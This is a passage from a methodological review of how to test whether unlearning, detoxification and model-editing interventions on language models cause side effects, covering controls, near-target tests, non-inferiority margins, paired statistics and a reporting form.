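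Comparing one model's results on the two tests is not enough to measure the effect of sharing, because web text might suffer more whatever the preservation data. Nor is comparing the two models on one test, because one source might preserve more of everything. A difference of differences removes both problems. If *L*(*p*, *t*) is the rise in loss on test *t* for the version with preservation data *p*, then

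$$D = \big[L(\text{web},\text{wiki}) - L(\text{wiki},\text{wiki})\big] - \big[L(\text{web},\text{web}) - L(\text{wiki},\text{web})\big]$$

Here *D* = (0.091 − 0.030) − (0.051 − 0.131), or about 0.14. *D* counts the same-source advantage once for each of the two tests, so the average advantage is half of *D*, or 0.07 nats. Average loss rose by similar amounts in the two versions, 0.080 and 0.071, so changing the preservation data mostly changed which test showed the damage.

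The original model's losses cancel in this formula, so a reader can apply it to any published grid, even one without a baseline. For the WikiText-2 and C4 perplexities in the GRASPrune pruning study, the average same-source advantage is 0.105 nats.

The design assumes that the two versions changed the target behaviour equally. MOIR's swap of the covariance matrix in model editing didn't quite meet this condition, since some matrices also produced weaker edits. Researchers can adjust each version until both reach the same edit success or the same amount of forgetting. The two preservation sets should also be the same size and be processed the same way. If the web text contains Wikipedia pages, the measured advantage will be too small.

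Repeating a run with new random seeds may not show all of the chance variation. Ling and colleagues ran RA² ten times on Zephyr-7B, and the standard deviation of MMLU accuracy was only 0.06 points. In another experiment, they varied the number of WikiText passages in the retain set, and MMLU accuracy was 56.6 per cent with 500 passages, 52.9 with 250 and 56.0 with 25. The dip at 250 suggests that the particular passages matter more than their number, although the reported results don't include how much each version forgot. With only one sample from each source, researchers running a swap could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the source, so each cell of the grid needs several samples.

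The grid also measures only the advantage that comes from the preservation data. If the toxic examples in a detoxification run came from Wikipedia, they would affect both versions equally and cancel out of *D*, but they might still bias the Wikipedia test. Estimating general damage, which *D* does not do, requires another column in the grid for data that neither version used for preservation, such as program code.

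### Ruling out an insensitive test

A side-effect test may show little damage because it is bad at detecting that kind of damage. This could also explain many results that look like source overlap, and it can make the controls misleading. If neither corpus in a swap reveals the damage, all four cells and *D* will be close to zero.

A weight matrix can be broken down into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the strongest 1 per cent of directions from matrices in nine middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the model on WikiText-103 and five reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K. As a control, they made random changes of matched size.

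| Part of the model changed | Average loss on reasoning benchmarks (points) | Rise in WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of matched size | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Attention: the content it passes on | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| Attention: the choice of words to attend to | 19.5 | 0.10 |
| All of attention | 23.1 | 0.16 |
| Attention and feed-forward blocks | 27.4 | 0.22 |

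For a model with an initial perplexity of 6, a rise of 0.22 would be an increase in loss of less than 0.04 nats. Many papers would call that harmless, yet the model lost 27 points on reasoning. (The benchmark figures are approximate. Another of the study's tables puts the loss from changing the choice of words to attend to at 22.8 points instead of 19.5.)

Source overlap can't explain these results. Shihab and colleagues chose the layers and directions for these edits from the weights alone. Other parts of the study used text from GSM8K's training problems, not from Wikipedia. The edits involved no preservation data to protect performance on WikiText and no training that could have adapted the model to it, so the test must have been insensitive to the damage.

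One likely reason is that perplexity averages over every token. After the edit to which words the model attends to, it more often assigned a value to the wrong person or object in a problem, and it lost 11.8 points on a test of tracking references through a long passage. Few words in an encyclopaedia article may depend on that ability. If one token in a hundred does, and the loss on those tokens rises by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats.

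The perplexity results put the six conditions in almost the same order as the reasoning benchmarks, with only one neighbouring pair reversed, but the size of the perplexity changes is misleading. Changing which words the model attended to raised perplexity twice as much as the random changes did, yet harmed reasoning about ten times as much. The perplexity figures alone could not have revealed this. Larger cuts do show up in perplexity. Earlier work cited by Shihab and colleagues found that deleting the strongest tenth of the directions degraded it severely.

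A positive control can show whether a test is sensitive enough. The researcher deliberately damages a copy of the model by a known amount and checks whether the test detects it. Shihab and colleagues' experiment with partial deletions would suit this well. They reduced the strongest directions to 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of their original strength, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 57.8 per cent to 53.9, 46.8, 38.6 and 32.7 per cent respectively. Running a proposed side-effect test on the same series would show how much damage is needed before the test detects it. The damage in a positive control should resemble what the intervention might do, because a test that detects a loss of arithmetic ability may still miss a loss of ability in Korean.

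### Using several unrelated corpora

Testing on a broader range of text makes damage easier to detect. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a perplexity test of 10,000 sentences from several corpora, including BookCorpus, Wikipedia and OpenWebText. They used 50 of these sentences to screen GPT-J after single ROME edits from CounterFact, each applied to the original model. Most edits left perplexity close to normal, but a few raised it enormously. The 30 edited models with the highest perplexity scored close to chance on standard tasks, and at least one could no longer write coherent text.

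The usual locality score can miss this kind of collapse completely. Yang and colleagues describe two edits to GPT-2 XL. The last column shows scores on PIQA, a benchmark in which the model chooses the correct one of two solutions to an everyday physical problem, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker of Apple's Motion software becomes Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 0.546 |
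| Vanderbilt University moves from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 0.708 |

Locality gives a perfect score to the edit that destroyed the model and zero to the edit that left it working.

Yang and colleagues checked whether perplexity reflects wider damage by using various editing methods to produce 23 versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7B. The versions' perplexities ranged from normal to about 50,000, and versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on the benchmarks. This doesn't conflict with the results from Shihab and colleagues, because a perplexity of 6,000 can be good evidence that a model has collapsed even though a rise of 0.2 is poor evidence that it is unharmed. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for detecting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons.

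Their test also has some source overlap, because ROME's covariance matrix and some of the test sentences both come from Wikipedia. The damage was large enough that this overlap made no practical difference. For subtler damage, it would be better to report each corpus separately. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats on two corpora and 0.10 on a third, the pooled rise is only 0.04, and readers can't tell that most of the damage was on one kind of text.

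### Testing close to the target

Tests on unrelated corpora can all miss damage close to the target, as happened with RMU, whose WikiText perplexity did not change. To detect such damage, Ling and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers harmless but added material related to the forgotten subject.

They did this in three ways. First, they used the existing method of replacing a wrong answer in an MMLU question with a term such as "SARS-CoV-2". Second, they placed a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, such as one about abstract algebra. Third, they added only a short label, so an accounting question might follow the words "biosecurity risk" instead of "general biology". The table shows accuracy for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs for the unlearned versions. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training.

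| Model | MMLU (%) | With a replaced wrong answer (%) | After a WMDP question (%) | After a biosecurity label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

An ordinary MMLU test can be independent of the retain data and still miss most of the damage. RMU's retain data came from WikiText, which shares no source with MMLU, and the RMU model lost less than two points on ordinary MMLU questions. When the questions followed a WMDP question, it lost 26 points, which left it only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model could also name the pigment that makes plants green, but when the same question followed a note mentioning a biosecurity review, it answered "This is a saaaa".

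A test near the target can also change which method looks best. When Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of RA²'s push, MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 56.6 to 57.1 per cent, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0 to 24.0 per cent. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have chosen the worse version. RA² isn't clearly the best method on every test, though. In an additional experiment, at almost the same level of forgetting, negative preference optimization had higher accuracy than RA² after a WMDP question (45.3 per cent) but lower ordinary MMLU accuracy (54.2 per cent).

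The size of the damage also depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, RMU lowered ordinary MMLU accuracy from 72.9 to 57.3 per cent, so the usual test would have been enough to reveal the damage. Accuracy after a WMDP question fell further, from 73.0 to 44.5 per cent.

These tests need the original model's score for comparison, because added context can affect any model. The BLUR benchmark didn't include this score for its joined questions, but Ling and colleagues report one. On the joined WMDP questions, the original model scored only 0.238 and RMU scored 0.129, about 54 per cent of the original model's score.

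Newer methods may make near-target tests less independent. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found that collateral damage is concentrated near the forgotten knowledge, so they choose more retain examples from that neighbourhood. This is reasonable, but a test made from the same neighbours would then measure performance on questions the method already protects. The test would need neighbours from another source, or at least ones written in a different form.

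### Searching for failures

A researcher can search for questions that the changed model gets wrong, instead of fixing the questions in advance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) did this for unlearned models in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. The unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to up to 98.7 per cent of the test cases, although the original model could answer them.

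The preprint *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines a knowledge hole by four conditions. The prompt must be a valid question, the original model must answer it well, the unlearned model must answer it badly, and the forget set must not contain the answer. The first condition excludes meaningless prompts that no model could answer well, and the last excludes intended forgetting. The search starts with questions close to the forget set, then extends to failures further away, and a final step filters the results.

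The 98.7 per cent figure is the highest result from a search for failures, so it doesn't measure the share of the model's knowledge that unlearning destroyed. Suppose an unlearned model fails on 200 of 10,000 ordinary questions, or 2 per cent. A good search might find 75 questions and the model might fail on 74 of them. The failure rate among those questions is 98.7 per cent, but the rate among ordinary questions is still 2 per cent. The search shows that serious failures exist and where to find them. Estimating how common they are requires a random sample of the questions that users ask.

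Selecting questions that the original model answered well also favours that model. If it answers a question correctly only some of the time, the search may keep the question after a lucky attempt. Asking the original model the selected questions again, with fresh sampling, would show how much of the difference comes from luck. Running the same search against a model with a sham intervention, or another lightly altered model, would also help. If the search finds nearly as many failures there, the target part of the intervention didn't cause most of them.

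A later study, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), builds its questions without looking for failures first. GPT-4o extracts the structure of an answer in the forget set, such as a sequence of instructions, and writes a new prompt with the same structure about a harmless topic like gardening. To avoid repeated cooking recipes, the procedure pairs 15 subject areas with 10 types of task at random. Reusing the structure fits Chang and Lee's finding that performance drops most on questions grammatically similar to the forget questions. Because the topics are random, the failure rate is easier to interpret, though it still applies only to prompts that resemble the forget set in structure.

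### Predicting damage before unlearning

Knowing beforehand where damage is likely would help in choosing among the many possible tests. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tried to predict this from the text alone. They grouped WikiText-103 passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

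Damage was greatest on the forget sets and smallest on different topics, which were still affected. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget sets, by 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and by 2.4 on different topics. On multiple-choice questions written from the passages, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

The quantity that Su and colleagues predicted is the damage to an evaluation set *e* relative to the forgetting achieved on the forget set *f*:

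$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\ln(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage on the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage there as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average figures give a ratio of about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for different topics.

The predictors were a linear model and two kinds of decision-tree model. Each used 80 features, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. That distance was the strongest single predictor, and closer sets showed more damage. Su and colleagues tested the predictors on each of nine topics in turn, leaving that topic out when fitting them, and then on a tenth topic they had kept aside. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage that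 a predictor explains. Each row is for the predictor that did best on the nine topics and shows how it did on the tenth.

| Model | Method | R², nine topics in turn | R², tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

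The paper highlights the best predictor separately for each column. This introduces selection overlap into the evaluation of the predictor and makes the results on the tenth topic look better. For gradient ascent on Qwen, for example, the paper highlights the linear model's R² of 0.75, but nobody could have known to choose that model before seeing the tenth topic.

Su and colleagues suggest using the predictions to rank the riskiest combinations, not to estimate exact damage. It is hard to tell how good the rankings are. The paper reports a rank correlation as high as 0.93 for gradient ascent when each topic is left out in turn, but one of its tables, apparently for the same procedure, gives 0.54 for Llama. The NPO and UNDIAL interventions were also weak, multiplying perplexity on the forget sets by only 1.05 to 1.65. When that factor is close to 1, the denominator of ρ is close to zero,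 so small measurement errors can change the ratio a great deal.

Every passage in the study comes from WikiText-103, so even the "different topics" share a source with the forget set. This may make the damage look larger than it would on text from other sources, because lowering the probability of Wikipedia passages could make the model worse at Wikipedia's style. Testing the same unlearned models on a few hundred forum posts or pages of code would show how much of the damage on different topics extends to other kinds of text, and whether distance between embeddings still predicts damage when the source changes.

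## Deciding whether "no side effects" is supported, and reporting it

A score that doesn't fall significantly is weak evidence of no side effects, because a small test can miss a large loss. Suppose a model solves 64 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems before an intervention and 49 afterwards. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −19 to +1 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the drop is not significant, yet a loss of 18 points fits the data as well as no loss. The smaller the test, the more likely it is that a real loss will be reported as "no significant drop".

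Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, notes this about its own test, which used more than 11,000 paired trials.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a new treatment only has to be about as good as the existing one. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) explains that they fix a margin in advance and take as the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least that much. Researchers have to reject this hypothesis to conclude that the new treatment is good enough.

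For a side-effect test, the non-inferiority margin Δ is the largest loss that will still count as no material harm. If *d̂* is the measured change in the score and SE its standard error, the claim passes when

$$\hat d - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat d) > -\Delta$$

The lower end of the 95 per cent interval must lie above minus the margin. For loss, where higher is worse, the upper end must lie below the margin. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 0.025 level, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes in its audit of decision models. A small test makes the claim harder to support under this rule, because it gives a wide interval. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the same rule for any engineering paper that claims to match a baseline at lower cost.

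### An example with MMLU

When Sepahvand and colleagues detoxified Gemma-2B with REPO, its MMLU accuracy went from 41.8 to 42.2 per cent. With about 14,000 questions, and treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.418 \times 0.582}{14{,}000} + \frac{0.422 \times 0.578}{14{,}000}} \approx 0.0059$$

The interval is therefore 0.4 ± 1.16 points, or roughly −0.8 to +1.6. The result passes a margin of 1 point and fails a margin of 0.5. (If the published average gives each of MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight, the interval should be somewhat wider.)

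Sepahvand and colleagues describe the accuracy of all five detoxified models as comparable to the original's, but the same calculation gives a different result for the model detoxified with RMU. That model scored 41.1 per cent, which gives an interval of about −1.9 to +0.5 points. The drop is not significant either, but it fails the 1-point margin because the interval extends below −1.

### Pairing by question

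Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so much of the luck in which questions the test happens to contain cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. When answers are simply right or wrong, only the questions on which the two models differ matter. If *g* is the share that went from wrong to right and *l* the share that went from right to wrong, then

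$$\hat d = g - l, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose REPO changed the outcome on one question in ten, with 728 gained and 672 lost. The change is still 0.4 points, but the interval narrows to −0.1 to +0.9, which passes the 0.5-point margin. The result would pass as long as fewer than about 29 per cent of the questions changed. For RMU, the same rate of change would give an interval of −1.2 to −0.2, so a paired analysis would show a clear loss where the unpaired one was inconclusive.

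Nobody can do this from the published averages. Researchers have to record both models' answers under the same question labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work to tools, had 5,000 outcomes per condition but did not link them across conditions, so it calls its equivalence claim "suggestive".

Miller also suggests scoring the probability of the correct answer where possible, which removes the randomness of sampled answers. This score also detects losses of confidence that accuracy would miss.

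Pairing doesn't help if the items are not independent. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Perplexity has the same problem on a larger scale. WikiText-2's test set contains many thousands of tokens but only 60 articles, and the tokens within an article are related. If the change in loss varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.04 nats, the interval is about ±0.01 nats, however many tokens the articles contain. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the paired standard error for REPO were half its true size, the correct interval would be −0.6 to +1.4, and the result would fail the 0.5-point margin again.

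### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the bias from source overlap. In the earlier worked example, the loss rose by 0.02 nats on WikiText and by 0.10 on forum posts. Testing on more WikiText articles would narrow the interval around 0.02 and increase confidence that the rise on WikiText is below a margin of 0.03, but the rise on forum posts would still be 0.10.

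The interval also covers only questions like those tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain and is usually what matters for a side-effect claim. But even that wider population contains only questions like MMLU's. A pass on MMLU is evidence that the model can still write in Korean or follow a long conversation only to the extent that someone has shown that those abilities rise and fall with MMLU scores after this kind of intervention.

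### Choosing the margin

The margin can decide the outcome, so researchers should fix it before seeing any results and give a reason for it. Krishnamachari prefers a margin based on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, over a round number. A margin that suits one purpose may be far too wide for another. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, counts a model's scores in the two languages as equivalent if they differ by less than 10 points, which matches the tolerance of its difficulty levels. By that standard, the 5.5 points that LLaMA2-7B lost on MMLU with UniDetox would be immaterial.

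If nobody fixed a margin in advance, researchers can still test one and label the analysis exploratory. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on tool-using models, did this with a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the results were in. Researchers can also report the tightest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For REPO, without pairing, that margin is just under 0.8 points, which readers can compare with the loss they could accept. Researchers can't pick a convenient margin afterwards and announce a pass, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

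Repeated interventions need a stricter approach. Ren and colleagues calculate that a 3 per cent loss of utility per unlearning request could add up to 45 per cent after 20 requests. A developer who expects 20 requests and can accept a total loss of 5 per cent would have to keep each loss below about 0.26 per cent. For a model that starts at 42 per cent on MMLU, that is about 0.1 points, and MMLU has far too few questions to confirm a loss that small. It makes more sense to compare each new version with the original model and apply the 5 per cent limit to the total loss. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small losses accumulate, each within its margin.

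The test also has to be large enough for the margin. If an intervention does no harm on average but changes the outcome on one question in ten, it has a 96 per cent chance of passing a 1-point margin on MMLU, but less than a 50 per cent chance of passing a 0.5-point margin. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the interval would be about ±5 points, which is too wide to test a tight margin.

### Several tests at once

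How to handle several tests depends on the claim. Suppose an intervention harms 20 abilities by exactly the margin. Each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent. A paper that lists only its passes can therefore report a favourable result for a harmful intervention. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, guards against this by correcting for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. *PRISM* used 98 per cent intervals to make a similar adjustment for its five equivalence claims.

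If the claim is that every test passes, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, because an ability that has suffered a material loss has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its test, however many other tests there are. But harmless interventions fail more often as tests are added. With ten independent tests and a 96 per cent chance of passing each, a harmless intervention passes all ten only about two-thirds of the time. A few large tests are therefore better than many small ones, provided they cover the abilities at risk.

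### Subgroups behind an average

An average score can pass while one group does badly, just as an overall MMLU score would hide most of RMU's loss in the subjects near its target. Krishnamachari advises against averaging across conditions that matter separately.

But testing every subject against the same margin won't work either. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject. If one outcome in ten changes, the interval for a subject is about ±4 points, so even an unharmed subject would fail a 1-point margin. It is more practical to name the groups most at risk before the test, such as subjects close to the target or speakers of a particular dialect, and collect enough items for each. Under the same assumptions, an unharmed group needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of passing a 2-point margin. For the remaining groups, researchers can publish the changes and their intervals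 without claiming no loss.

### Repeated runs and a sealed test

Everything so far concerns one finished model. A claim that a *method* does no material harm must also account for differences between training runs, with each run counted as one observation. Suppose five runs with different random seeds change MMLU accuracy by +0.4, −0.3, +0.1, −0.9 and +0.2 points. The average change is −0.1 points, and the 95 per cent interval, calculated with the wider multiplier needed for so few runs, is −0.7 to +0.5. The method passes a 1-point margin on these questions but not a 0.5-point margin. A paper that reported only the first run would show an improvement. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds. The preservation data should also vary between runs, since the choice of passages can matter more than the seed.

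Researchers should also leave the final test data unused until they have fixed every setting, to prevent selection overlap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of public AI institutes, calls failure to separate tuning data from final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting an evaluation. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test.

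Those proportions don't suit side-effect tests. On MMLU, they would leave 2,800 to 4,200 questions for the final test and give an interval of around ±1 point, so a harmless intervention could easily fail a 1-point margin. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and reversing them would be better here. Sealing also doesn't remove source overlap, because a sealed portion of WikiText comes from the same source as the rest.

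### Grades of claim

No set of tests can support a claim of "no side effects." The wordings below are ordered from weakest to strongest, each with the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unchanged on the preservation corpus | Held-out items from that corpus, with the whole interval inside a margin on both sides |
| No material loss on a named test | A test that shares no source with the intervention data and played no part in choosing settings; a margin fixed in advance; a lower bound above minus that margin |
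| No material loss on a named test or close to the target | The same, plus harmless questions related to the target from a source the method did not use, with the original model's score on the same questions |
| No material loss on independent tests | Several unrelated corpora and tasks as well as near-target questions; a positive control for each kind of test; a pass on every one; results for subgroups; repeated runs if the claim is about a method |

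REPO's WikiText-2 perplexity for GPT-2 small belongs in the first row, although the paper gives no margin or interval. REPO's MMLU result for Gemma-2B would qualify for the second row if someone had set a 1-point margin beforehand. Neither result supports a general claim about the other model. None of the three papers on detoxifying GPT-2 has the evidence required for the last row, but that doesn't mean their methods do serious harm.

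Even the strongest wording should name the tests. A reader who needs a model for legal translation can then see that nobody tested it.

### A reporting form

The form below collects what a reader needs to assign one of these grades. The last column fills it in for REPO as published.

| Item | What to report | REPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Exact wording, and whether it concerns one model or a method | Detoxification "does not degrade downstream task performance" |
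| 2. Target data | Source corpus, version and split; for synthetic text, the generator and prompts | 24,576 toxic continuations of WikiText-2 sentences; no split given |
| 3. Preservation data | The same details, and how the method uses the data | Harmless continuations of the same prompts, with a KL penalty |
| 4. Selection data | Everything used to choose settings, checkpoints or stopping points | Settings listed, but not the data behind the choice |
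| 5. Overlap checks | Method, threshold or sequence length, and result | None |
| 6. Controls | Sham interventions, preservation swaps and positive controls | A cross-entropy baseline, which is a partial sham |
| 7. Margins | Size, reason and date fixed, for each test | None |
| 8. Untouched corpora | Tests from sources that appear nowhere in items 2 to 4 | MMLU, for Gemma-2B only |
| 9. Results per test | Scores before and after, paired change with interval, number of items and runs, subgroups | Scores before and after; one MMLU average, no interval |
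| 10. Gaps and access | Abilities left untested, and where to find item-level results | Reason given for not running GPT-2 on MMLU; code promised on acceptance |

Most entries would take one sentence. Items 2 to 4 matter most because a reader can run a new test on a released model but can't work out which text its makers used to choose a checkpoint.

### Existing reporting standards

Current guidance covers much of the statistics. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide to testing language models. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to a benchmark's scope. It also advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results, which would make paired analysis possible. Princeton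 University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this and warns that averages can hide how severe the failures are. The International Network's guide adds power analysis but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it has no rule for deciding when a loss is small enough. Krishnamachari's tutorial has such a rule, and its ten-item checklist covers seeds, paired comparisons and intervals, but not where the data came from.

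*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest reporting scheme, drawing on 52 papers about evaluation practice. It has entries for splits, holdouts and contamination, and it records which part of a benchmark each score comes from, so that a result on algebra isn't hidden in a mathematics average. It leaves commitments made before a run, which would include a margin, to separate preregistration systems.

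Earlier standards each describe one object: a dataset (datasheets), a model (model cards), or a benchmark (benchmark cards). A side-effect claim depends on how the data used to change the model relates to the data used to test it. Even if both are fully documented, readers could still have to discover for themselves that they share a source. The form's items on intervention data and overlap would therefore work better as an addition to Evaluation Cards than as a separate document.

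It is fair to worry that researchers won't use a longer reporting form. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The form will not fix these omissions unless journals, conferences or customers require it.

### Cost, comparability and undisclosed data

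The strongest objection to these checks is their cost. Training with ten seeds, then repeating the runs with different preservation data, could turn one run into twenty or more. That is affordable for a small model or an edit that takes seconds, but it may not be for a very large model. Its developer can instead limit the claim to the one version it intends to release, which needs no repeated runs. Pairing by question needs only saved answers, and testing on an untouched corpus needs no training. Those two steps should come first because they address the most noise and the most obvious bias for the least money. Running controls on a smaller model can also help, but the results may not apply to the larger one, since RMU's effects differ greatly between models.

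Researchers also reuse tests so they can compare their results with earlier papers. Sepahvand and colleagues give this reason for relying on a single toxicity detector, and it would apply equally to WikiText-2 perplexity. Comparability is a good reason to keep the old test, but not to leave out others. Using the same dataset also doesn't ensure that results are comparable, since two of the detoxification papers report starting WikiText-2 perplexities eight points apart for the same GPT-2 medium. Sharing a script and publishing item-level losses would make results easier to compare than just naming the same dataset.

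The last objection is that nobody outside a company can establish independence when the model's original training data are secret. This matters less in a before-and-after comparison, because contamination from pretraining partly cancels out, but a test the model has memorised may still measure recall of the answers instead of the skill. Newly written, private questions reduce that risk. The form mainly concerns the intervention data, which the people who carried out the intervention have, or at least chose. If they used text from a commercial model and can't tell what that model had memorised, they should enter "unknown" and claim independence only for the tests where they can show it.
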